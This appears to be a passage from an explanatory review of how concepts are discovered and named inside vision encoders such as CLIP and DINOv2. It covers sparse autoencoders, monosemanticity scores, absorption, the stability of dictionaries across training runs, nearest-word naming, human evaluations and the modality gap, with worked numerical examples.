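Human labels gave the best concept scores on all three datasets, and the main argument against them is cost. Debole and colleagues suggest collecting them for the lowest-quality concepts. They also suggest taking the automatic annotator's confidence into account during training. Stronger vision-language models may also close some of the gap. The ones in this study were modest by current standards, and the researchers left out larger ones because of the compute they require. Better labels would make the scores more accurate, but judging by the 0.41 on CelebA, they probably wouldn't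 be enough to stop leakage.

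## How are concepts discovered without using words?

Methods that start from images look for components that recur across the embeddings of many pictures. Each recurring component is a candidate concept, and a person can work out what it responds to by looking at the pictures that share it. Nobody has to guess beforehand which words suit the encoder, but the researcher's choice of training data and settings still strongly affects which patterns turn up.

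### Clusters and factors

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, cuts photographs of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network and clusters the resulting vectors. For zebras, one cluster might contain patches of stripes and another patches of grass. CRAFT, a 2023 method, replaces the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each vector as a sum of shared concept vectors, so a patch can be part stripes and part grass. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write both methods, along with the sparse autoencoder, as versions of one problem:

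minimise ‖A − ZD‖²

Each row of A is the embedding of an image or part of one. Each row of D, the dictionary, is a concept vector, and Z contains the amount of each concept in each embedding. The methods differ mainly in their constraints. In ACE, each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every segment gets exactly one concept. CRAFT allows mixtures but requires that no number in Z or D be negative.

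DCBM, the method of Prasse and colleagues, is a modern relative of ACE. It takes 50 training images per class, and a segmentation model such as Segment Anything proposes regions in each one. The method cuts out a rectangle around every region, embeds the crops with CLIP's image encoder and groups the embeddings into clusters, usually 2,048 of them. The centre c of each cluster becomes a concept. For a new image with embedding x, the concept's score is

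(x · c) / ‖c‖²

and a linear classifier predicts the class from the scores. On ImageNet, this procedure needs 96 per cent fewer images for finding concepts than methods that use the whole training set.

A person can see what a concept consists of by looking at the crops in its cluster, but a crop can't isolate dim light or motion blur. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, make a similar criticism of ACE and other methods that define concepts as pieces of the input. DCBM's scores also come from the embedding of the whole photo, so a high score for a cluster of beaks doesn't prove that the encoder found a beak in that photo.

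The selective bottleneck of Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, builds on CRAFT. It factorises the activations of an existing classifier and then measures the cosine similarity between each image's activations and each concept vector. These similarities are hardly ever exactly zero, so a linear classifier that uses them all will draw on nearly every concept for every image. To prevent this, the method subtracts a learned offset from each similarity, keeps the k highest results and sets the rest to zero:

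kept scores = TopK(similarities − offsets)

The concepts that survive vary from image to image. On ImageNet, an average of 42 out of 3,000 concepts influenced the scores for any class, compared with 4,238 for Label-free CBM. Many of those 4,238 probably had only a tiny influence, but a reader can't easily tell which ones to ignore.

Schrodi and colleagues also edited a saw blade out of a photo, and the similarity to the matching concept fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. This is some evidence that the concept depends on the blade, although half of the similarity remained. Their main experiments used ResNets, an older type of image classifier, rather than CLIP.

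### The sparse autoencoder

Non-negative factorisation can't handle CLIP embeddings without modification, because they contain negative numbers, and it doesn't naturally train on small batches of data. Rao and colleagues' *Discover-then-Name* uses a sparse autoencoder, a type of network that has neither problem.

The network has two layers. The encoder takes an embedding x, subtracts a learned vector b and computes one number for each of m features:

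u = E(x − b) + e

Here E is a matrix of learned weights and e holds a learned offset for each feature. For an embedding of 768 numbers, m might be 6,144 or 24,576. The next step produces the activations z, most of which should be zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

z = ReLU(u)

The decoder then rebuilds the embedding from the dictionary entries d₁ to dₘ:

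x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the encoder, the offsets and the dictionary together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

over many embeddings. This is the same trade-off between error and total weight as in SpLiCE. But SpLiCE's dictionary consists of word embeddings chosen beforehand, whereas here the dictionary is itself a result of training. SpLiCE also solves a new optimisation problem for each image, while a trained autoencoder needs only one pass through the encoder.

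The alternative to the penalty is a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets all others to zero. To illustrate both options with invented numbers, suppose the embedding is (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and the dictionary has four entries. For simplicity, let b and e be zero, and let the encoder compute the dot product of the embedding with each dictionary entry.

| Feature | Dictionary entry | Encoder output | After ReLU | After top-2 |
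|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |

With two active features, the decoder gives

0.80 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.58 × (0, 0.8, 0.6) = (0.80, 0.464, 0.348)

This is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.0036. ReLU also keeps feature 3, and adding 0.06 × (0, 0.6, −0.8) makes the reconstruction exact. The two-feature description is shorter but loses a little information. None of the features has a name, so finding out what feature 2 means would require looking at the images that activate it.

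Both ways of enforcing sparsity have side effects. The penalty on total activation makes the activations too small, as it did with the word weights in the SpLiCE example. The top-k rule avoids this but allows a photo of a blank wall as many features as one of a crowded market. A variant called BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of images, so complicated images can use more features than simple ones.

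Some features also stop activating for any input. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, found about 300 such dead features among 6,144 in their top-k dictionaries for CLIP. One remedy is an extra loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct the error the active ones leave.

### Does a feature respond to one kind of image?

A low reconstruction error doesn't mean that the individual features make sense. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore designed a score for monosemanticity, the degree to which a feature responds to just one kind of thing. They run a large set of images through the model and rescale the feature's activations to between 0 and 1. A separate encoder, normally DINOv2, measures how similar each pair of images is. The score is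 the average similarity, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where aₙ is the rescaled activation for image n, sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images n and m, and both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but a feature active on only a few images could then never score close to 1, as some do. The version here follows the verbal description of a weighted average.)

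Two photos of parrots might have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a photo of a ruler. If a feature's activations are 1 and 0.8 for the parrots and 0 for the ruler, only the parrot pair counts and the score is 0.9. If the ruler's activation is 0.5 instead, the three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score falls to 0.48.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed paid workers the 16 images that most activated each of two features and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority choice matched the score 79 per cent of the time. When the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was only about 56 per cent, barely better than guessing, but it rose to well over 90 per cent for the largest differences.

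The best features in the largest dictionaries, which had 64 times as many entries as the embedding, scored 1.00, but the averages were much lower. For CLIP's last layer, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, depending on the type and size of the dictionary, compared with 0.0135 for CLIP's original neurons. A typical feature is therefore a much less clean detector than the best ones, which included features for koalas and hockey.

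The comparison with CLIP's own neurons may also exaggerate the improvement. Those neurons all scored close to 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, and that is probably the average similarity of two random images. An ordinary neuron activates to some degree on every image, and after rescaling, most images will have a middling weight. Its score would then be near the average even if its 16 top images all showed parrots.

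The score favours features whose images look alike. CLIP's accident feature may represent a single concept, but DINOv2 won't rate a photographed crash and a cartoon one as very similar. A feature for white cars with a crumpled bonnet would score higher. The workers' question also favoured visual similarity, because it asked which images looked alike. A high score is therefore good evidence that a feature is visually uniform, but the images of a low-scoring feature may still have something in common.

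### How settings affect the grain of the concepts

The researcher chooses which embeddings the autoencoder learns from. Prasse and colleagues argue that concepts learned from large general collections work well for ImageNet but are too coarse to tell similar species apart, so they take their crops from the dataset they want to classify. A dictionary can only cover patterns that occur in its training images, and more of its entries will represent common patterns than rare ones.

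The choice of layer and position also matters. Most current image encoders cut a picture into square patches and compute a vector, called a patch token, for each one. An autoencoder can learn from these tokens or from the one embedding that summarises the picture. Even a feature learned from patch tokens can depend on much more of the picture than a single patch. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) points out that a feature labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to fur.

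To tell whether a feature responds to local content or to the wider scene, Ro and colleagues made two crops of each picture, shifted by one patch, and compared where in the overlap the feature was active. A feature for fur should stay on the fur, but one that depends on the wider scene may jump to a different patch, even though the pixels in the overlap are identical. In three CLIP models, a large group of features stayed in place, while smaller groups moved a lot. Removing each group in turn showed that the stable features carried mainly fine spatial detail and the unstable ones mainly information about the whole scene.

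Sparsity has a more direct effect. With 12,288 features on CLIP's last layer, Pach and colleagues varied the number of active features per image:

| Active features per image | Variance explained | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The dictionary with the cleanest features misses more than two-thirds of the variation in the embeddings. No row in this table is obviously correct, and Pach and colleagues chose 20 as a compromise.

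Larger dictionaries tend to produce finer concepts. A feature for dogs in a small dictionary may become separate features for terriers, hounds and puppies in a large one, which researchers call feature splitting. This makes it hard to say how many concepts a model has, because the number found depends partly on the dictionary's size. Comparing features' top images won't necessarily reveal splitting. In the dictionary with 12,288 features, Pach and colleagues found only 20 pairs that shared at least 11 of their 16 top images. The dictionary therefore has few near-duplicates, but it could still contain split features, because features for terriers and hounds wouldn't share top images.

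Absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs, is a more awkward problem. Suppose the perpendicular unit vectors d and s are the directions for dogs and spots, and a dalmatian's embedding is d + s. A dictionary with entries for d and s rebuilds it with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary that also has an entry for dalmatians, (d + s)/√2, needs only one activation of √2, or about 1.41. The error is zero in both cases, so the penalty is lower for the single entry, which also leaves a slot free under a top-k rule. But the "dog" feature is then inactive for dalmatians, so it looks like a general dog detector with unexplained gaps.

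Most of the work on absorption concerns language models. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention it as one possible reason the dictionary entries they found for CLIP weren't perfectly at right angles, but didn't test for it.

### Hierarchical dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from the nested Russian dolls, try to keep general and specific concepts in one dictionary. In the version that Pach and colleagues used, the features come in a fixed order, and training adds up the reconstruction errors for several nested groups:

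error = Σ ‖x − x̂(first m features)‖

with m taking, for example, the values 100, 300, 700 and 1,600. The first 100 features have to rebuild every image as well as they can without the others. A general dog feature in this group can't leave dalmatians to a later feature without increasing the error for the first group, so the design should reduce absorption.

Pach and colleagues tested whether the groups match a hierarchy that people use. They trained on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, with group sizes based on the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the top 16 images and measured how far down the taxonomy the pictured species still belonged together, on a scale where 2 means the same phylum and 4 means the same order. From the most general group to the most specific, the averages were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06.

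They take this as a sign that the dictionary can align with the taxonomy. The overall trend is in the expected direction, but it is weak. The three features in the first group should resemble kingdoms, but their top images mostly came from the same class, and they were narrower than the features in the second group. Top images may understate how broad these features are, since a feature active for all animals could still be most active for birds.

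Zaigrajew and colleagues instead nest the number of active features. Their autoencoder rebuilds each embedding from its strongest feature, then from its strongest 2, 4, 8 and so on, always choosing from the whole dictionary, and adds up the errors. This gives good reconstructions at many levels of detail. But the features it uses first are those with the highest activations for that image, which aren't necessarily the most general.

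The explanations can also be too detailed. The version used to interpret CLIP leaves about 83 per cent of its 6,144 features at zero for an average image, so about 1,050 are active, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding. It explains over 99 per cent of the variance, but a person would have to ignore most of the active features to get a readable explanation.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

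Training starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. To measure this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained dictionaries four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired up the entries of two dictionaries one to one in the way that gave the highest total cosine similarity, and they took the average over the pairs. A value of 1 means that both runs found the same entries. These are their results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 concepts:

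| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, ReLU with penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top-k | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret the average of 0.54 for top-k to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a rerun and the rest are new. The average could be the same if most entries had a mediocre match. In one of their examples, the second most important feature for recognising a rabbit had no counterpart closer than 0.58 in the other run. Either way, it is risky to say that a model "has" a concept because one training run found it.

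Their remedy, the Archetypal SAE, restricts where dictionary entries can lie. An ordinary entry can point anywhere in the space, including directions in which there are no images. An archetypal entry has to be a weighted average of real embeddings. Averaging over hundreds of millions of embeddings would be impractical, so the method first summarises the data as 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is

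D = WC + Λ

where C contains the centres and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The relaxed version, which is the one in the table, also learns a small correction Λ. It explains almost as much variance as the top-k autoencoder and is far more stable.

Some of this stability may come from the procedure rather than the structure of the model being explained. The published pseudocode starts each dictionary entry at one of the cluster centres, so if two runs share the same centres, their dictionaries start in the same place. The factorisation in the third row also shows that a stable method isn't necessarily a good one.

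A test with known answers gives better support. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from sets of nine to twenty. They checked whether each object had a feature whose activation showed whether it was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal dictionaries scored 94 per cent and the top-k ones 81. Answering "absent" every time would score between 56 and 80 per cent, depending on the size of the set, so 81 is a poor result. However, they set the dictionary size to the exact number of objects, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

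### Discovery in DINOv2 and in CLIP

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used an archetypal autoencoder to build a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, with an average of eight active per token. The dictionary explained over 88 per cent of the variance. They examined which features matter for classifying objects, outlining them and estimating depth. For each task, a linear layer computes the answer from DINOv2's tokens, so the answer is approximately a sum of contributions from the features. A feature's average contribution is its average activation multiplied by the dot product of its dictionary entry with the task's weights.

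The three tasks drew on largely different features. Outlining objects relied on features for boundaries, and depth estimation on three families of cues that people can use with one eye closed. Classification relied partly on features that Fel, Wang and colleagues call "Elsewhere". In a picture of a rabbit, for example, such a feature is active everywhere except on the rabbit. English has no ordinary word for this, and someone listing concepts for recognising rabbits would be unlikely to include it. Other features responded to image-wide properties such as lighting and motion blur.

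*Archetypal SAE* describes another archetypal dictionary for DINOv2, with one feature for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one that was active for barbers but not for their customers. If the barber feature behaves this way beyond the pictures shown, an encoder trained without captions can represent something close to a social role, although the feature might depend on posture or scissors.

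CLIP seems to go further than DINOv2 in grouping pictures that look different. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), CLIP's accident feature responded strongly to both news photographs and stylised drawings of crashes. In DINOv2, the same pictures activated several separate features for visual details, such as crumpled metal in the photographs. The suggested explanation is that captions link photos and drawings that don't look alike.

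This is plausible, but the failure to find an accident feature in DINOv2 is weak evidence by itself. A larger dictionary, other training images or even another random seed might have produced one. The explanation is more convincing given the controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, which found that DINO grouped images by colour and style more than CLIP did. They also connected both encoders to language models and tested them on 20 sets of questions about images. CLIP did much better when the answer depended on text in the picture, while DINO was slightly ahead on purely visual questions.

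A feature found in DINOv2 is stronger evidence of visual structure independent of language than one found in CLIP, because DINOv2 learned without captions. Words still had some influence, because ImageNet's noun categories affected the choice of DINOv2's training images, and ImageNet also supplied the images for the 32,000-feature dictionary. A feature found in CLIP might have formed even without captions, but finding it there doesn't show whether it would have.

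Fel, Wang and colleagues also question the assumption, shared by most of these methods, that a concept is a direction. Their dictionary entries overlapped more than expected if each concept had its own nearly independent direction. They propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each an average of a few typical examples. A patch of rabbit fur might lie near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures. This would fit the encoder's design, in which each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors and the model adds the results. A concept would be a bounded region around a typical example, so moving far enough along a "rabbit" direction would leave the region instead of making the patch more rabbit-like.

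The proposal that concepts are regions is still tentative, and part of the overlap between dictionary entries may come from the archetypal method. In the earlier DINOv2 comparison, a measure of this overlap was 0.97 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder and 0.73 for the ordinary top-k one. If concepts are regions, an autoencoder that learns directions may need several features to cover one concept, which could easily be mistaken for feature splitting.

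## How does a discovered feature get its name, and how often does the name fit?

A dictionary may have thousands of features, and few researchers will look at the images for all of them, so most projects name features automatically. Some methods choose the name from a single vector, while others use words or pictures that activate the feature.

### The nearest word

The simplest method is the nearest-word rule of *Discover-then-Name*. Rao and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the images of Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures, ignoring the captions. In the version they tested on people, an embedding has 1,024 entries and the dictionary has 8,192 features. A feature with dictionary entry d gets its name from their list of 20,000 common words:

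name(d) = the word v with the highest cos(d, t(v))

where t(v) is the word's embedding.

If only one feature were active, the autoencoder's rebuilt embedding would point in the same direction as that feature's dictionary entry. The word nearest to the entry is therefore, in effect, the one-word caption CLIP would match to an imaginary picture containing only that concept.

The naming step uses no pictures, so pictures can serve as an independent check on the names. But the step uses only a feature's dictionary entry, which determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. It ignores the autoencoder's encoder, which determines which images activate the feature. A feature can therefore have a suitable name and still be active for pictures where the name doesn't apply, as when a feature named "plane" was active for an airport terminal. Rao and colleagues expect such errors wherever CLIP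 has learned that two things tend to occur together.

### How two concrete properties can get an abstract name

The three-number embeddings from the sleeping-dog example show another way for the method to fail. "Dog" was (1, 0, 0), "asleep" was (0, 1, 0) and "comfort" was (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Suppose an autoencoder has learned three features, and these words are the whole vocabulary:

| Feature's direction | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "asleep" | Similarity to "comfort" | Name |
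|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.76 | comfort |
| (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.71 | dog |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | comfort |

The first feature points equally along "dog" and "asleep", so it responds most strongly to sleeping dogs. Its similarity to "comfort" is 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.71 × 0.48, or about 0.76, while its similarity to "dog" and to "asleep" is only 0.71, so it is named "comfort". Yet the feature has no component along the third axis, which only "comfort" uses. Someone who read the name without looking at the pictures might conclude that CLIP had learned an abstract idea.

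The third feature consists entirely of what is distinctive about "comfort" in this example. It gets the same name with a lower score.

The rule always returns a word, and the winning score can look meaningful even when no word fits. If the 20,000 words pointed in independent random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, another random direction would have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero with most of them, but about 0.13 with the nearest. With 100,000 words, the similarity to the nearest would be about 0.14. Real word embeddings cluster together, so these figures are only illustrative, but it seems better to compare a winning score with the winning scores of random directions than with zero.

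One remedy is to set a minimum similarity and label every feature below it "unnamed". In the example, a minimum of 0.7 would remove the name from the third feature but leave the sleeping-dog feature labelled "comfort". A minimum of 0.8 would remove both names and keep "dog". A threshold filters out features that are far from every word, but it can't separate a good match from a bad one with the same score. It also doesn't show whether an unnamed feature has no recognisable theme or has one that the list lacks a word for. Still, the label "unnamed" would at least prompt someone to look at the pictures.

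Listing the next-best names would also help. The sleeping-dog feature would appear as "comfort (0.76), dog (0.71), asleep (0.71)", and a reader would have a fair chance of guessing what it is.

### Changing the vocabulary

The list could also include phrases. If the embedding of "sleeping dog" were the sum of the vectors for "sleeping" and "dog", rescaled to length one, its similarity to the first feature would be 1 and the problem would disappear.

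Rao and colleagues tried this with real features that shared a name. Two features were called "bridge", but the pictures for one showed arch bridges and the pictures for the other suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the right phrase. Two features called "tree" likewise became "christmas tree" and "tree in field".

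They also removed the words first chosen as names. Without "bridge", the two bridge features were named "prague", a city with a prominent arch bridge, and "lisbon", a city with a prominent suspension bridge. Without "tree", the other pair were named "ornaments" and "branches".

The features were identical throughout, so a change of name doesn't indicate a change in the model. The replacement names also make some sense. "Lisbon" is a reasonable second choice for suspension bridges, so the error would be hard to spot in a list of names, and a reader could take it as evidence that CLIP recognises a particular city. The same thing may have happened with "tokyo", the word that GRACE weighted most heavily for rickshaws, although GRACE starts from words and never names a discovered feature.

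A longer list doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also adds more wrong names to choose from. Of the five features that most influenced one of Rao and colleagues' classifiers towards "landbird", three were named after birds, one was called "forest" and one was called "clic".

### Parent features

Nearest-word naming has a particular problem with the nested Matryoshka autoencoders, because a later feature's dictionary entry may contain only what the earlier, more general features left out. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for baked potatoes whose nearest word was "Inspiron", a line of Dell laptops. A more general feature already covers potatoes, so the later entry represents roughly the difference between a baked potato and a potato.

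Their solution is to work out which general features a specific one depends on and add them back. They applied the autoencoder to small patches of each image instead of the whole picture, so they could see which features were active in the same place. For a possible parent i and child j, they computed

C(i, j) = (activation of j in patches where i is also active) / (total activation of j)

and treated i as a parent if the result was at least 0.75. They then looked for the word nearest to

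b + d(child) + the sum of d(parent) over all parents

where b is the autoencoder's constant vector. In practice they also weight each entry, partly by how strongly it is active in the 30 patches that most activate the child. With the potato feature added back, the baked-potato feature got a sensible name.

This method depends on a good vocabulary even more than the simple one does. Suppose our toy dictionary had a general feature for dogs, (1, 0, 0), and a later one, (0, 1, 0), that was active only on sleeping dogs. The simple method would name the later feature "asleep", which is too broad. Adding the parent feature gives the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which the three-word list names "comfort". The correction only works if the list contains something like "sleeping dog".

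Wittenmayer and colleagues used a much richer list of common words, multi-word expressions, and frequent words and word pairs from web captions. They also put each entry into noun, verb and adjective templates, such as "a photo of someone {}" for verbs, and kept the best-scoring form. The usual templates, such as "a photo of a {}", had favoured nouns.

For two of their sources, they kept only entries above a minimum concreteness, which is people's rating of how easily the senses can perceive what a word refers to. This should reduce errors like "comfort". But because this filter removed many abstract words beforehand, a shortage of abstract names in the results would be weak evidence that the model lacks abstract features.

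### Words and pictures that activate the feature

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, avoided comparing directions by training a new kind of CLIP. They widened the embedding to 55,296 entries and set negative entries to zero, which was enough to make most entries zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, and the text and image encoders share the same features, so a word activates them just as a picture does. To name a feature, they ran 98,619 words and 80,000 images through the model and found the words and images that activated it most.

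Each feature has two lists to compare, its top words and its top images. For the "dog" feature, the top images included photographs, abstract logos and pictures of the written word, all consistent with the top words. Qin and colleagues report that the words and images agreed for most features, and show examples.

Some features are hard to name with a single word. The top images for a "British" feature show currency, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities, a pattern found in many geographical features. A rule that allowed only one word could easily have named the British feature after a single city, and someone reading only the words might have thought it was about cities. Another feature responds to both the dog rose and its fruit, rose hips, so any single word would describe only part of it.

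Names can also go out of date if training continues. Qin and colleagues followed features through training and found one whose best label changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham". The dog-rose feature had at first responded to red fruits and various animals.

Both lists contain only the strongest activations. In the toy example, the first feature activates at 1 for a sleeping dog at (0.71, 0.71, 0) and at 0.71 for an awake dog at (1, 0, 0). If the collection has enough sleeping dogs, the top images will all show sleeping dogs. The name "sleeping dog" would fit all of these images but would leave out the feature's quite strong response to awake dogs.

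Some methods ask a multimodal language model to describe a feature's top images. PCBM-ReD, the method proposed in *Concepts from Representations*, uses such a model to label and filter its discovered concepts. The model can write its own phrase, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of names. But these methods have the same limitation, because images that share one property usually share others. If every top image shows a dog asleep on a sofa, the images alone can't show whether the feature depends on the dog, the sleep or the sofa.

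Counterexamples would help settle this, as they did for CLIP's "Brazil" feature, where Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag counted against the broader label "South America". Somebody had to choose those pictures to test the label, because they would never have appeared among the images that activate the feature most.

### Learning a name from positive and negative images

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, used images without the feature to choose its name. They started from broad labelled concepts, such as "plant" or "vehicle", and trained a model that represents each one with a vector of 16 numbers instead of a single score. They then trained sparse autoencoders on these vectors to find narrower sub-concepts. No text encoder maps words into this vector space, so they couldn't name a sub-concept by finding the nearest word.

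Instead, they divided the ImageNet training images into those that activated a sub-concept and those that didn't, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their CLIP embeddings. They then gave the classifier the embeddings of 20,000 common words, as if each word were an image, and named the sub-concept after the word with the highest score.

The classifier learns what distinguishes the two groups, so a property that is equally common in both should have little influence on the name. If sofas also appeared in many pictures without the feature, "sofa" should score lower. The classifier still has trouble separating properties that nearly always occur together. The yes-or-no labels also treat a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. And the classifier learned only from image embeddings, which occupy a different region from text embeddings, so it may not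 rank words as sensibly as it ranks pictures.

### Human judgements of fit

Three of these projects asked people about the names or the images behind them, but they asked quite different questions:

| Study | Features | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 15 autoencoder features and 9 CLIP neurons | 22 | Rate from 1 to 5 whether 12 top images share a concept and whether the name fits it | Autoencoder features generally rated higher than neurons on both questions |
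| Wittenmayer and colleagues | 908 features | 107 after exclusions | Write a one- or two-word name for five top images | People's names were closer to the assigned names than to random ones |
| Hill and colleagues | A selection of ImageNet sub-concepts | 20 | Say whether an image shows the named thing | Yes in 54.8% of answers, no in 38.7% |

Rao and colleagues deliberately included poor matches, taking five features from the 2,000 whose dictionary entries were closest to their assigned words, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000. As the similarity fell, people saw less of a common theme in the images. This suggests that labelling the lowest-scoring features "unnamed" would mostly affect features that are hard to interpret anyway. However, some features had a clear theme but a bad name.

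With only five features at each level, one unusual feature could change the results considerably. The comparison with neurons is also less direct because a different method, CLIP-Dissect, named the neurons. The better name ratings could partly reflect the naming method, although this wouldn't explain why the images seemed more consistent. The familiar examples from this project, such as "asleep" and "sunglasses", come from features that were already close to their words, so they show how well the method can work rather than its typical performance.

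Wittenmayer and colleagues' study is much larger. It is also a better test in one respect, because participants wrote their own names without seeing the assigned ones. A language model then measured how similar the two were in meaning. The assigned names were closer to the participants' names than random names were, and the difference was far too large to be chance. But a wrong name can easily be closer than a random one, so this comparison doesn't measure how many names were right. For a picture of a baked meal, "baking dish" would be wrong but still much closer than a random word to what people write.

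Only Hill and colleagues' study directly measures how often names and images agree. People said yes for 54.8 per cent of the images labelled as having the named sub-concept, compared with 0.9 per cent of randomly chosen images. That is clearly better than chance, but low enough that one should check a name before relying on it. A "no" doesn't always mean that the name was bad, because a well-named sub-concept may have been active on the wrong image. The labelled images were apparently not just the strongest examples, which makes this a harder and more realistic test than looking at top images.

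Participants also judged whether each name was an example of its parent concept, as "lorry" is of "vehicle". They considered the two related, or the same, in 67.9 per cent of answers, compared with 4.0 per cent for random words. This question involved no pictures, so participants could accept any plausible kind of vehicle, even if the name had nothing to do with the sub-concept. The 20 participants were mostly students, colleagues, friends and family of the researchers. Each answered many questions, so the 445 answers about images are less informative than answers from 445 people would be.

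### Checking names against pictures

Two larger tests don't depend on people rating features one at a time. In one, Wittenmayer and colleagues took the ten most active features in each picture from COCO, a standard photo collection, and asked GPT-5-mini whether the picture contained what each feature's name described. As a baseline, they repeated the test with names chosen at random from each method's own set. By GPT-5-mini's judgments, the names from Wittenmayer and colleagues' method matched the picture 42.8 percentage points more often than the random names did. The gap was 26.2 points for Zaigrajew and colleagues' hierarchical autoencoder and 20.4 for Rao and colleagues' method.

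This is a sizeable improvement, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the naming, because the three methods also differ in their autoencoders, training images and vocabularies, and only Wittenmayer and colleagues' features describe patches. A name can fail the test because it misdescribes the feature or because the feature was active in the wrong picture, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. A wrong name can also pass by luck. If a feature for table legs is named "chair", the name will often be correct for pictures of dining rooms.

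Rao and colleagues used human labels instead of a judge. They took scene photographs that people had labelled for 102 attributes, and used those attributes as the vocabulary for naming their features. This was one of the cases where they discarded features below a minimum similarity. For each photograph, they counted the attributes that the people and the features both assigned, then divided that count by the number that either assigned. The average was 18.3 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent when they used CLIP to score the attribute words directly against each picture.

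Neither figure is high, and the method that started from words did slightly better. That isn't very surprising, since the autoencoder wasn't trained to find these particular attributes. But it suggests that finding features first and naming them afterwards may be a roundabout way to detect attributes that are already known.

Wittenmayer and colleagues also looked at where automatic names go wrong. Some are near-misses, and others describe something that merely occurs alongside the feature. In other cases the list lacks the right word, or English has no ordinary word for a shape or texture and the feature gets the name of a similar-looking object, such as "pigs knuckles". Names agreed slightly less well with people's descriptions when a feature was active in many images. Wittenmayer and colleagues expected this because such features cover more varied pictures and are often more abstract, so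 even people find them harder to label briefly.

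## Do images and words use the same features inside the model?

Naming a visual feature after its nearest word assumes that a direction in the model's embedding space means the same thing for images and text. CLIP's training gives some reason to expect this, because it rewards similarity between matching images and captions, but images and captions still end up in separate regions of the space. When researchers train one autoencoder on both, many of its features respond only to images or only to text.

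### The modality gap

Liang and colleagues (2022) described the modality gap, in which CLIP's image embeddings lie in one narrow cone and its text embeddings in another. The simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which can't exceed 2 because every embedding has length one. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports distances of 0.72 for a small CLIP model and 1.08 for SigLIP2 on web images and captions from the LAION collection. A linear classifier could tell CLIP's image embeddings from its text embeddings perfectly, yet CLIP still matched an image or caption to the right partner among 256 candidates 97 per cent of the time.

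The sleeping-dog example shows how both can be true. We can add a fourth entry to the three-number embeddings, 0.6 for every image and −0.6 for every word, and multiply the other entries by 0.8 to keep the length at one. The photo then becomes (0.64, 0.48, 0, 0.6) and "dog" becomes (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6).

| Word | Similarity without the gap | Similarity with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.80 | 0.15 |
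| comfort | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| asleep | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The fourth entries contribute 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36 to every score, so a constant gap like this one doesn't change the order of the words. However, it can change which words pass a fixed minimum similarity. A minimum of 0.5 would accept all three words without the gap and none with it.

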